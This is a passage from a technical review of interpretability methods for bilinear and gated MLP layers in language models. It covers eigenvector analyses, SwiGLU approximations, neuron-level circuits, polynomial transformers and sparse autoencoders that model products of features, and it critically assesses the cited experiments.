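However, the balance between the eigenvalues is weak evidence for an AND, because a single hidden unit with random weights would also have nearly balanced eigenvalues. A unit that computes (w·x)(v·x) has two nonzero eigenvalues, (w·v + |w||v|)/2 and (w·v − |w||v|)/2, which are equal and opposite if w and v are perpendicular. Random directions in this model's 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04. The circuit's two eigenvalues match those of a single unit whose w and v have a cosine of −0.03. The circuit is convincing because of how the input features line up with its eigenvectors. The negation features and the sentiment features form separate clusters, in the places that an AND requires.

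The activation predicted from these two eigenvectors alone has a correlation of 0.66 with the real one, or 0.76 on inputs where the not-good feature is active. With the best rescaling, the prediction accounts for about 44% of the variance in the first case and 58% in the second. The remaining eigenvectors, the SAE's errors, or both must account for the rest.

A rank-two circuit can also contain more than two interactions. Pearce and colleagues list 13 input features that contribute to the circuit. If nine of them belonged to one group and four to the other, there would be 36 pairs between the groups, all covered by the same two eigenvectors. A person can understand the circuit because "negation times negative sentiment" describes it briefly, even though the table of pairs isn't especially short.

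### Two eigenvectors per output feature

Pearce and colleagues say they picked this circuit by hand. To find out whether low rank is common, they tested many SAE features in the TinyStories model and in two larger models trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters, using a layer about two thirds of the way through each model. They approximated each output feature by its top eigenvectors and correlated this approximation with the feature's real activation, using only inputs on which the feature is active.

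A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of around 0.65, and the average rose steadily with more eigenvectors. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. In a random sample of nine features from the largest model, the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, and six were above 0.8.

These are good results for two directions out of several hundred or more. A correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance unexplained, and it ignores differences in scale. If the approximation were always half the true activation, the correlation would be 1.

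The more serious problem is that the correlations are measured only on inputs where the feature is active. With 30 of 2,048 features active at a time, the average feature is active on about 1.5% of tokens, so the measurement leaves out the other 98.5%. Pearce and colleagues explain that correlations are generally lower on inactive inputs because noise dominates. But a description of a feature should also predict when the feature is inactive, and the published correlations can't rule out frequent false alarms. If a feature is active on 15 of 1,000 tokens and its approximation is large on 5% of the other 985, there are about 49 false alarms, more than three for every token on which the feature is active.

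The result also depends heavily on the SAE. In the largest model, the researchers trained five SAEs on the same layer's output, each for twice as long as the one before:

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with two eigenvectors | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Only the output directions changed; the layer's weights stayed the same, and the SAEs reconstructed its output almost equally well. Low rank therefore depends on both the layer and the chosen features, and a researcher with a poorly trained SAE would have concluded that the layer isn't low-rank. The correlation was still rising at the end of training, so even longer training might improve it further. These SAEs had four times as many features per dimension as those in the main experiment, and their best average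 correlation was still only 0.59.

Describing the whole layer requires the eigenvectors for all its outputs. In the TinyStories model, two eigenvectors for each of 2,048 output features give 4,096 squared terms, while the layer has 2,048 hidden units. This description is useful because it explains each output feature briefly, but it is no shorter than the original layer.

### Perpendicular directions can blend features

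Pearce and colleagues warn that an eigenvector won't necessarily have a single meaning, and that requiring the eigenvectors to be perpendicular may make them harder to interpret when many eigenvalues are large. The features a layer uses may overlap, in which case perpendicular directions can't match them all.

Suppose an output is (a·x)² + (b·x)², where a and b are directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6. The eigenvectors point along a + b and a − b, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. The first eigenvector has a cosine of 0.89 with both a and b. Someone who examined only that eigenvector might mistake it for a single meaningful feature, although the layer computes two separate ones.

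Blends of this kind appeared in the earlier paper's one-layer model. Pearce and colleagues studied the direction that favors "swim" over other verbs. Several eigenvectors had a clear meaning. One with a positive eigenvalue responded to stories about aquatic animals, while one with a negative eigenvalue responded to water that people don't swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths. But the top positive eigenvector responded both to phrases such as "love to", which need a verb after them, and to passages about putting on clothes, where "swim" begins the word "swimsuit".

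They expect eigenvectors to mix patterns more in language models than in their digit classifier, because language inputs are sparse. If each digit image filled only one quarter of the frame, one eigenvector could hold a different pattern for each quarter without conflict. They suggest combining eigenvectors with dictionary learning, the approach behind SAEs. The ICLR paper proposes applying dictionary learning to the bilinear tensor itself, which would allow directions that aren't perpendicular.

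### The price of a bilinear layer

The method gives exact results only for models with bilinear layers, so its usefulness depends partly on how well those layers perform. On TinyStories, Pearce and colleagues found a loss of 1.337 for the bilinear version and 1.321 for SwiGLU after the same number of passes through the data. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to reach the bilinear model's loss. After equal training time, the losses were nearly the same, at 1.337 and 1.336. Abohwo and Mosen also found similar losses on TinyStories. On MNIST, their bilinear layer had about twice the loss of SwiGLU, but both reached 97.8% accuracy.

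These comparisons involve small models, and even a small disadvantage may keep developers from switching. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed language models still use gated MLPs by default. It concludes that a bilinear layer requires training from scratch, though Pearce and colleagues have also converted an existing model by fine-tuning it.

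## Gated MLPs in widely used models

Eigenvectors can't describe the gated MLPs of deployed models exactly. Llama and Qwen models use SwiGLU, and Gemma models use a similar function, GeGLU. A hidden unit (neuron) in these layers is nearly a product of two readings on some inputs and nearly zero on others, so its output isn't a fixed sum of pair terms.

### Where SwiGLU departs from a product

A SwiGLU neuron takes a gate reading g and a linear reading u from the residual stream. Its output is

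Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g × sigmoid(g)

The sigmoid function rises from 0 for very negative numbers to 1 for very positive ones. When g is large and positive, the output is close to gu, as in a bilinear layer. When g is large and negative, it is close to zero. Near zero, Swish(g) is about g/2 + g²/4, but this approximation soon fails as g grows in either direction:

| g | Swish(g) | g/2 + g²/4 |
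|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.07 | 2 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3.93 | 6 |

Multiplying the approximation by u gives gu/2 + g²u/4. The first term contains pairs of features, but the second contains triples. For example, if g = a₁ + a₂ and u = a₃, the second term includes a₁a₂a₃/2. Fifty active features form 22,100 triples, compared with 1,275 pairs, counting those that repeat a feature. The coefficients on the pairs also change with g, because the neuron computes roughly gu/2 when g is near zero but roughly gu when g is large and positive.

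For a single input, a researcher can still list the pair terms exactly. The output is gu multiplied by sigmoid(g), so sigmoid(g) scales every pair term in gu by the same factor. But this factor depends on all the features that affect the gate, so the researcher has to recompute it for each input.

The two readings also have different roles, unlike in a bilinear layer, where swapping them doesn't change the output. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (Breslow, 2026) shows that applying any nonlinear activation function to one reading generally breaks this symmetry. For example, a SwiGLU neuron outputs −3.93 when g = 4 and u = −1, but −1.08 when g = −1 and u = 4.

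A ReLU gate is simpler than a Swish gate. *Divine Benevolence is an x^2* (Queiruga, 2026) shows that a neuron with a ReLU gate is exactly quadratic when the gate is open and zero otherwise. The layer is therefore piecewise quadratic, and each output has one exact interaction matrix for each combination of open gates. Two neurons allow four combinations, and a layer with thousands of neurons allows far too many to list.

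Trained SwiGLU models depend on large positive gate values, the range in which the neuron is close to a product. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that suppressing these values made small trained models worse. But models trained from the start with a gate that suppresses them differed from SwiGLU models by only about 0.1% in performance. The dependence therefore seems to be learned rather than required for language modeling.

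### Closed gates still contribute

A neuron with a negative gate reading can still produce output, because Swish falls as low as −0.28 before it returns toward zero. Around that minimum, at g ≈ −1.3, the curve is flat, so the neuron outputs about −0.28u and acts almost like a linear map instead of multiplying two readings. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, found that 62 to 83% of gate readings are negative at a given token in ten gated models.

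These small outputs add up. An MLP tends to write partly against what the previous layer added to the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, the previous layer's contribution lowers the MLP's output in the same direction by about 34% of the contribution's size. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan set the closed gates of one MLP to zero, the effect disappeared. They also trained two models further while gradually removing the negative values, and the models' losses ended up 0.165 and 0.341 nats higher. An explanation that covers only the neurons with open gates would miss these effects.

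Researchers have dealt with gated MLPs in four ways. Some fit a polynomial to the layer or retrain the model with bilinear layers, which produces tables of feature pairs. Others sort neurons by the angles between their weights or trace circuits through whole neurons, without listing the feature pairs inside each neuron.

### Sorting neurons by the angles between their weights

Each gated neuron has three weight vectors: one for the gate, one for the linear reading and one for the direction it writes to. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, sort neurons by the cosines between the output vector and the other two:

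| Output compared with the linear reading | Output also lies along the gate vector | Output is unrelated to the gate vector |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite direction | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Unrelated | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

Two vectors count as related if their cosine is above 0.5 or below −0.5, a much stronger resemblance than random directions would show. For cosines with the gate vector, only the absolute value matters, because reversing the signs of both the linear and output weights leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged.

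A conditional enrichment neuron might have a gate that detects when a verb is likely to come next, while its other two vectors both represent the word "review". When a verb is likely, the neuron strengthens any existing evidence for or against "review".

In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they also read, and the share reaches half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. The last layers have few neurons of this kind, and those are more often depletion or proportional change neurons. Gerstner and Schütze found the same general shift from enrichment toward depletion in all 12 models they examined.

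The other three quarters count as orthogonal output neurons, but many of them also write partly along the direction they read, with cosines below the threshold, so they don't form a separate group. The class names describe what a neuron does when its gate is open. If the gate value is slightly negative, a conditional enrichment neuron weakens the direction it would otherwise strengthen. Since most gates are closed at any given token, this reversal must be common, and the same mechanism makes MLPs write against the previous layer.

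Gerstner and Schütze found neurons in which the gate vector and the linear vector stand for the same property, even though the two vectors are nearly perpendicular in most neurons. They call this double checking. One such neuron in OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, promotes "well" when both vectors indicate that "well" is already a likely next word. It responded most strongly to "Oh" in a text that continued with "well".

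Double checking is possible because two perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). If a feature points along (1, 1) and has activation a, each reading is a/√2 and their product is a²/2, so the feature is multiplied by itself. Using perpendicular vectors makes the check more precise, because both readings are positive for only a quarter of all directions in the plane, compared with half if both used (1, 0).

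A researcher therefore can't tell from the angle between the two reading vectors whether a neuron combines different features. That requires comparing each feature with both vectors, which amounts to computing the neuron's pair table. It is also unclear how common double checking is, because Gerstner and Schütze's evidence comes from a handful of case studies, mostly of neurons in the last layers that they expected to be easy to interpret.

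### Fitting a quadratic function

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) replaces a trained layer with the quadratic function that has the smallest average squared error. This function has a coefficient for every pair of inputs, so each output has an interaction matrix that researchers can analyze like a bilinear layer's.

The best coefficients depend on which inputs the average covers. Belrose and Rigg assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, or a mixture of several. Each neuron's reading y then follows an ordinary bell curve, and the averages over all inputs reduce to integrals over one variable. For inputs with a mean of zero, for example,

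average of φ(y)xⱼ = Cov(y, xⱼ) × average of φ′(y)

Here φ is the activation function, φ′ is its slope and xⱼ is one coordinate of the input. Researchers can use formulas like this to compute the fit from the weights and the distribution's mean and covariance, without running the model on text.

If g and u are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the best quadratic fit to a single SwiGLU neuron's output is about 0.21u + 0.5gu, which accounts for 82% of the variance. Allowing one cubic term, g²u, raises this to more than 99%.

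Belrose and Rigg report a better result, explaining more than 95% of the variance, but for a much simpler network that classifies handwritten digits and has one hidden layer with ReLU and no gates. They also derive the formulas for gated layers but don't test them on one, and they leave transformers to future work. Their most direct check of the original network's behavior used the linear fit rather than the quadratic one. The network's accuracy fell below 50% when they removed from the images four directions that the linear fit had identified.

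The computation this method requires also grows quickly with input size. Images of 784 pixels have 307,720 distinct products of pixels, and the covariance table of these products has about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg therefore computed a first solution for uncorrelated pixels and improved it by training on random samples. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct products, and a cubic fit would be infeasible.

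The Gaussian assumption may be a bigger problem in language models. A feature that is active on 0.3% of tokens barely affects the covariance, so a fit can be accurate on average and still be wrong whenever that feature is active. Belrose and Rigg acknowledge that the assumption won't suit every application and suggest using their solution as a starting point for training on real inputs.

### Retraining a gated model as a bilinear one

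Pearce and colleagues changed the model instead of approximating the gated layer. They used a general form of Swish, z × sigmoid(βz), in which β controls how sharply the gate closes and is usually 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always one half, so the neuron outputs gu/2 and the layer is bilinear.

Pearce and colleagues tried this on TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model. In one run they set β to 0 immediately, and in another they lowered it gradually, but both runs reached the same loss. They also trained the original model on the same kind of text for comparison:

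| Model | Additional training (tokens) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.559 |
| Original | 105 million | 2.294 |
| Bilinear | 105 million | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million | 2.354 |

The fair comparison is between the bilinear model and the original after additional training. The bilinear model's loss was 0.16 higher after equal training and 0.06 higher after it had trained on nearly five times as much text. By then the original's loss had leveled off, while the bilinear model's was still falling. The bilinear model has a lower loss than the original without additional training, but that comparison is misleading because the original had learned from a different mix of text. The additional training took little compute, since 500 million tokens is about 0.02% of the three trillion used to train TinyLlama, and it needed only one GPU.

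The conversion changes what the layers compute. A neuron with g = −4 used to output −0.07u, but at β = 0 it outputs −2u. Every gate that was closed is now open, and training has to adjust the weights to compensate. The resulting pair tables are exact for the bilinear model, but not for the original. Pearce and colleagues warn that the conversion may alter the model's knowledge and circuits in unpredictable ways, and recommend using the bilinear model itself instead of treating it as a guide to the original.

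### Dividing the credit for a product

Another approach is to leave the neurons as they are and look for the ones that matter. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the credit for an output back through the model and keeps the neurons that receive the most credit.

To divide credit between g and u, Arora and colleagues hold sigmoid(g) at its value on the given input, so that each neuron becomes a constant times gu. They then multiply each of g and u by the output's rate of change with respect to it. For gu, this gives gu to g and another gu to u, twice the total. They therefore halve both amounts, a step known as the half rule, which keeps the total credit the same from layer to layer.

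Suppose g is 3, with 2 from feature A and 1 from feature B, and u is 2, all from feature C. If the constant is 1, the neuron outputs 6. Half of the credit goes to g and half to u, so A gets 2, B gets 1 and C gets 3. Splitting each pair term evenly between its two features (4 for A with C and 2 for B with C) gives the same result. For a product of two features, this even split is also the Shapley division of credit.

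The credits no longer show which features interacted. A neuron layer that computed three separate squares, with values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C, would give the same credits even though no two features interacted.

Holding the sigmoid constant can also give misleading results when a gate is closed. At g = −1, Swish is −0.27. If g fell to −2, the frozen version would give −0.54, but the true value is −0.24, which is closer to zero than −0.27. Arora and colleagues test every circuit in the original model, so their results don't rely on the approximation.

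Other researchers divide credit differently. For attention, Arora and colleagues hold the attention weights constant, as Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs did, so the query and the key get no credit. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, instead give one third of the credit each to the query, the key and the copied information. They point out that scores depend on the rule used, which makes them hard to interpret. They tested their method on older models without gated MLPs. Ranking components by the scores of their connections gave much the same order as ranking them by the damage from cutting those connections. But some components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, even those without the task under study.

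### A few hundred neurons

Arora and colleagues tested their circuits on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They kept the neurons with the most credit and set the others to their average activations. Keeping about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons preserved almost all of the preference for the correct verb form. Setting only those 200 or so neurons to their averages removed most of that preference.

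Circuits made of SAE features were about the same size as circuits made of neurons. Earlier comparisons had favored SAEs partly because researchers compared them with the coordinates of an MLP's output instead of its neurons, and circuits made of those coordinates are about 100 times larger. The rest of the difference came from a less accurate attribution method. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, unlike SAE features.

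However, the test uses only four simple sentence patterns and measures only the difference between two verb forms. The average activations still supply everything the sentences have in common, so the 200 neurons don't have to produce the verb on their own.

The connections between neurons were far less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 neurons with the most credit, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections, or around 100 per neuron, to preserve 80% of the preference.

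For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Arora and colleagues found a circuit of 257 neurons and picked out 23 with clear descriptions, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". Changing the activations of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

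Evidence from transcoders also suggests that neurons are useful units. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features nearly copy single neurons. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, these copies made up 58 to 83% of all feature activations. They were also the features that reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder.

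Shabalin and Piotrowski describe each neuron by two directions, the sum and the difference of its linear and gate vectors. When a neuron is strongly active, one of these directions approximately predicts its activation, so the neuron can be described without a product. This simplification fails for weaker activations. For example, the sum is 6 both when g and u are 3 and when g is 6 and u is 0, but the output is 8.6 in the first case and zero in the second.

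### Few neurons can hold many pairs

Even a small set of neurons can combine many feature pairs, because every feature that overlaps with a neuron's two reading vectors enters its product. With 50 active features, one neuron combines up to 1,275 distinct pairs, and 200 neurons contain up to 255,000 pair terms. Arora and colleagues didn't measure how many of these terms matter.

Individual neurons seem to mix unrelated properties. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, a 2026 paper, splits one Gemma 2 2B neuron's gate weights into several parts, including one for expressions of time, one for negation and one for code that builds graphical interfaces. For the parts the paper shows, sentences written to match a part's description activated the neuron more strongly than neutral sentences did. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a neuron's weaker activations cover several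 unrelated topics, although its strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's.

A single interaction can also be spread over many neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases from web text and searched for transcoder features and single neurons that respond to each one. For 76% of the phrases, the text that most activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase, and the feature was active on it. For single neurons, the figure was close to zero.

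## Products of three or more features

When one layer's products feed into another layer that multiplies, the output can contain products of four features. Each further layer adds so many combinations that nobody could list them. Researchers can calculate with these products, either by comparing whole networks or by adding products to a dictionary of features, but so far they have interpreted only a small share of these products, mostly pairs.

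### How depth raises the order

The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of inputs that any of its terms multiplies together. One bilinear layer has degree 2. A second layer multiplies outputs of the first and reaches degree 4, and L layers reach degree 2ᴸ. The table counts the distinct terms of the highest degree for a single output, first for a residual stream of width 768, as in GPT-2 Small, and then for an input with 50 active features:

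| Bilinear layers | Degree | Terms in 768 coordinates | Terms in 50 active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 295,296 | 1,275 |
| 2 | 4 | 14.6 billion | 292,825 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.1 billion billion | 1.65 billion |

Sparse features make the list of terms for one layer manageable, but after three layers even a single input has more than a billion terms.

A function with many terms can still be simple. For example, (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₇₆₈)⁴ contains all 14.6 billion terms of degree 4, yet computing it takes only 767 additions and two squarings. This is the polynomial's factored form. A stack of bilinear layers is also a factored form, because its weight matrices determine every coefficient. Two layers with 768 hidden units each have about 3.5 million weights, while the full list of degree-4 coefficients for all 768 outputs would have 11 trillion entries. The weight matrices form a tensor network,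 which is a set of small arrays joined by sums over shared indices.

The factored form makes it easy to compute quantities such as the network's output for a given input or the overall size of its coefficients. It provides no similar shortcut for finding the largest coefficients, which are needed to interpret the interactions.

### Transformers made of polynomials

Ordinary transformers aren't tensor networks, because the softmax and the Swish function aren't polynomials. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) tested how much performance a model loses without them. Riggs replaced the SwiGLU layers with bilinear layers, and replaced the softmax weights in each attention head with the product of two sets of scores, each computed from its own query and key weights.

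This change makes attention easier to write down but adds interactions. With 50 active features at each token, a single score has 2,500 pair terms, and the product of two scores has up to 6.25 million terms. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that such an attention layer has degree 5, counting the copied information. A bilinear MLP after it doubles the degree to 10. Stacking twelve of these pairs of layers, to match the depth of GPT-2 Small, would give a degree of a trillion.

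Riggs trained four models with about 500 million parameters each on web text, one for each combination of the two MLP types and the two attention types. The fully polynomial model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. The attention layers accounted for nearly all of this difference, since bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed almost equally well.

Several caveats apply to the 4%. Polynomial attention has twice as many query and key matrices, which made the models about 10% larger. Softmax attention ran much faster because it had specially optimized code, but Riggs counted every training step as equally fast. Smaller models, about the size of GPT-2 Small, did much worse with the polynomial parts. Riggs suspects this is because the training code was tuned for softmax models of that size. Taking all this into account, Riggs estimates that polynomial attention is between 15% worse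 and 10% better than softmax attention. The trained models normalize their queries and keys, so they aren't exactly polynomial.

Polynomial attention could need less computation than softmax attention on very long texts. Its computation can grow in proportion to the length of the text and the cube of the head dimension, while that of softmax attention grows with the square of the length. With a head dimension of 128, polynomial attention needs less above roughly 16,000 tokens. But the rank of its attention pattern can't exceed the square of the head dimension, a limit softmax attention doesn't have.

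One argument for these models is that scaling an input doesn't change which parts of the network it affects or in what proportions. This is true of a single bilinear layer, where doubling the input multiplies every output by four. But if the layer's output is added to a residual stream, doubling the input x turns x + B(x) into 2x + 4B(x), which doubles the size of the layer's output relative to the input.

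A reader commented that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had run similar experiments in 2022 without publishing them. According to the reply, Redwood tried to interpret ordinary networks by splitting them into terms of different orders, and this approach would fail on tensor transformers too because the number of terms grows exponentially. Making a model polynomial therefore gives researchers an exact formula, but they still need a way to work with it without writing out its terms.

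The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* describes TensorLens, which avoids high degrees without changing the model. It writes an entire ordinary transformer, including the softmax, as one four-way array that multiplies the input vectors. The array is different for every input, so the interactions are hidden in its entries. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a width of 768, the array would have about 590 billion entries.

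### Comparing two networks without expanding them

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare two polynomial networks by treating all the coefficients of each network as a vector and computing the cosine between the two vectors. A cosine of 1 means the networks compute the same function, up to a positive scale factor. They compute the cosine using a recursion from *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025), without writing out the vectors.

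The recursion relies on a simple fact about products. Suppose a hidden unit in one network computes (l·x)(r·x), where l = (1, 2) and r = (3, 1), and a unit in the other computes (l′·x)(r′·x), where l′ = (1, 0) and r′ = (1, 1). Their coefficient tables are:

| First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|
| 3 1 | 1 1 |
| 6 2 | 0 0 |

Multiplying matching entries of the two tables and adding the products gives 3 + 1 = 4. Multiplying two dot products gives the same number without building either table, (l·l′)(r·r′) = 1 × 4 = 4. Because the order of the two readings doesn't matter, the method also computes the product with l′ and r′ swapped, (l·r′)(r·l′) = 3 × 3 = 9. The average of 4 and 9, 6.5, is the overlap of the two symmetric interaction matrices.

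Doing this for all pairs of hidden units and combining the results with the output weights gives a table G of overlaps between the first layer's outputs in one network and those in the other. In the second layer, G replaces the ordinary dot product, so l·l′ becomes lᵀGl′. The same steps repeat for each later layer. Each bilinear layer needs only a few matrix multiplications, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of layers, even though the number of coefficients grows much faster.

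In deep networks, this shortcut accounts for reordering within each layer but not for every regrouping across layers. For example, one network might compute (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) and another (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄). Both outputs equal x₁x₂x₃x₄, but the first layers have no products in common, so every overlap is zero and the recursion gives a similarity of 0. A low score may therefore only mean that two deep networks group the multiplications differently, though a high score is good evidence that they compute the same thing. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say they symmetrize layer by layer because handling all reorderings would require the full list of coefficients.

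Most of their experiments avoid this problem because they use a single bilinear layer. In one, they trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers, starting with the digits 0 to 4 and adding one digit at a time. They then removed the 9s from the training data and later put them back. When computed only from the coefficients for the output "9", the similarity measure separated the training stages with 9s from those without. Comparisons of the raw weights or the model's outputs showed the change much less clearly.

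In another experiment, a model learned to add numbers modulo 113. Its accuracy on new examples jumped from chance to perfect, but the similarity measure showed that the weights kept reorganizing after the jump.

The only test with more than one layer used a language model with two attention layers, no MLPs and 2.9 million parameters. The researchers compared 101 checkpoints from its training. The similarity measure divided training into distinct periods, whereas other measures only separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

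The measure weights all input directions equally, as if inputs followed a bell curve in every direction, which real activations don't. In a toy task with four input numbers, it correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of the models' actual outputs for eight of nine input distributions. For the ninth, in which the last number was always −10, the correlation was 0.61. Many weights made no difference to the output in that case, but the measure still counted them. In language models, features that never occur together could cause the same problem on a larger scale.

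A similarity score can show that two networks differ and, at best, which output differs, but not which features' product changed. The researchers note that they demonstrated the method's ability to detect changes more thoroughly than its ability to trace them to particular components. The method does solve one problem for any future explanation, because a researcher who simplifies a polynomial network could use it to measure exactly how much of the original remains.

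### Adding products to a sparse autoencoder

Another approach is to look for products in a single activation vector instead of following them through the layers. An ordinary SAE can only add features, so it can represent "Starbucks" either with a separate feature for the company or by adding a "star" feature to a "coffee" feature. The sum would look the same for a text that happens to mention both a star and coffee. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) adds a third option, in which the product of the two activations contributes a direction of its own.

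PolySAE finds its features with the same kind of encoder as an ordinary SAE, but its decoder also contains pairs and triples. With 16,384 features and a width of 768, a separate direction for each pair would take about 103 billion numbers. The decoder therefore computes

rebuilt vector = b + Az + λ₂ Σᵣ (uᵣ·z)² cᵣ + λ₃ Σᵣ (uᵣ·z)³ dᵣ

Here z is the list of feature activations, b is a constant, and Az is the ordinary sum of features. In GPT-2 Small, each of the other two sums has 64 terms. Squaring uᵣ·z produces a product for every pair of active features, and cubing it produces one for every triple. All pairs share the same 64 output directions, so the extra terms make the SAE only about 3% larger.

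With 64 features active at a time, the decoder implicitly adds up 2,080 pair terms and 45,760 triple terms for each token, but its factored form lets it compute only 64 squares and 64 cubes. The interactions have low rank because the decoder is built that way, so this isn't a finding about the language model. However, Koromilas and colleagues found that using more than 64 terms brought no improvement in GPT-2 Small.

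### What the products contribute

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three training methods for each. They tested how well a single feature could identify properties such as a text's language, topic or sentiment. PolySAE's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 8 points higher. The gains were largest in GPT-2 Small, at 11 to 12 points, and smallest in Gemma 2 2B, at 1 to 5.

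But the reconstruction error was slightly higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, unchanged in two and lower in three. If the activations contained many products that an ordinary SAE misses, adding products should have reduced the error. The test of single features uses only the encoder's output, not the products directly, so the gains suggest that training with products leads the encoder to learn cleaner features. However, PolySAE also changes the ordinary part of the decoder by requiring perpendicular projections. In GPT-2 Small, this requirement alone raised the score by 2.9 points. Testing a decoder with the same projections but no products would show how much the products contribute.

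The researchers also tested whether the learned interactions merely reflect which features tend to occur together. For each pair of features, they compared the interaction's strength in the decoder's weights with the number of tokens on which both features were active, and found a correlation of only 0.06. In an ordinary SAE, the covariance of two features' activations had a correlation of 0.82 with the same count.

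These two numbers are hard to compare because covariance itself measures how features vary together, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed. A correlation of 0.06 shows that the decoder doesn't simply copy frequencies, but random weights would also have a correlation near zero. Koromilas and colleagues say that pairs that interact strongly but rarely occur together often form meaningful combinations. But as in attention heads, such an interaction may be a harmless by-product of training, unless it improves the reconstruction when both features are active.

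Among the 10,000 most active features, about 292,000 of 50 million pairs (0.6%) had a non-negligible interaction, which is still far too many to inspect by hand. The researchers had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini rate 70,000 of these pairs, and 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1. The prompt included words typical of each feature and sentences in which both were active, and the model rated whether the sentences matched the combined concept. The prompt didn't include what the product added to the reconstruction. Two features for "genetic" and "modified" would therefore probably score well in any dictionary, even without an interaction. Ratings for pairs that occur together but interact weakly would provide a baseline.

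The steering experiment has a similar gap, since it doesn't test the interaction. To make GPT-2 Small produce a combined concept, the researchers added the ordinary directions of the concept's two features to the residual stream but left out the product term. With features for Canada and oil, the model completed a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". Over 324 combinations of prompt and concept, the target word rose in the model's ranking of next words in 71% of cases and fell in only three cases. This is good evidence that PolySAE's individual features are useful.

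The evidence for triples consists of selected examples. One combines features for the ending "-ing", the stock market and investment at the word "Investing" in the name of a financial website. The researchers found such triples by starting from a pair with a strong interaction and choosing the active third feature with the highest score, leaving out common words. Three features that are active on the same word often seem related. The examples therefore show that some triples are easy to label, but not that the model depends on all three features together.

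### Features that are quadratic themselves

PolySAE multiplies features that are each a single direction, whereas bilinear autoencoders learn features that are quadratic functions of the activation vector. Each feature is a weighted sum of squares, like an output of a bilinear layer. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) trains these features to reconstruct all the products of pairs of coordinates rather than the vector itself. A vector of 1,024 numbers has about 525,000 distinct products. The autoencoder can calculate the error from overlaps between features without computing each product, using the same shortcut as the comparison of networks.

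A quadratic feature can describe shapes that a single direction can't. For example, x² + y² is constant on a circle, so one feature could respond equally to every point on it. Dooms and Gauderis looked for such shapes in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and found that the first digits of years form an off-center circle. They inspected about 50 candidates and showed the most interesting ones. About half had some nonlinear structure, though most concepts lay mainly along one or a few directions.

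Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, compared three versions of the autoencoder on Qwen 3.5 0.8B. The first allowed one square per feature, the second allowed about 16 on average, and the third set no limit. Relaxing the limit reduced the error each time. In the second version, five directions were enough to capture most features well. One feature places uses of the word "drug" between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. Without a limit, nearly all the features used many directions, so low rank appeared only when training required it. These experiments therefore don't suggest that the model's quadratic structure is naturally simple.

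The individual features also depend heavily on the training settings. Between autoencoders that differed only in how strongly they encouraged sparse activations, individual features agreed by 15 to 50%. The spaces spanned by all the features agreed by more than 90% when the settings were similar, while two random spaces of this size would overlap by less than 2%.

The difference arises because the same quadratic function can be split into squares in many ways. For example, x² + y² equals (x + y)²/2 + (x − y)²/2, but the two versions share no squares. The reconstruction error depends only on the space that the features cover, so only the preference for sparse activations and the limit on squares can distinguish between sets of features that cover the same space. Dooms and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask which set is easiest to interpret rather than which is true.

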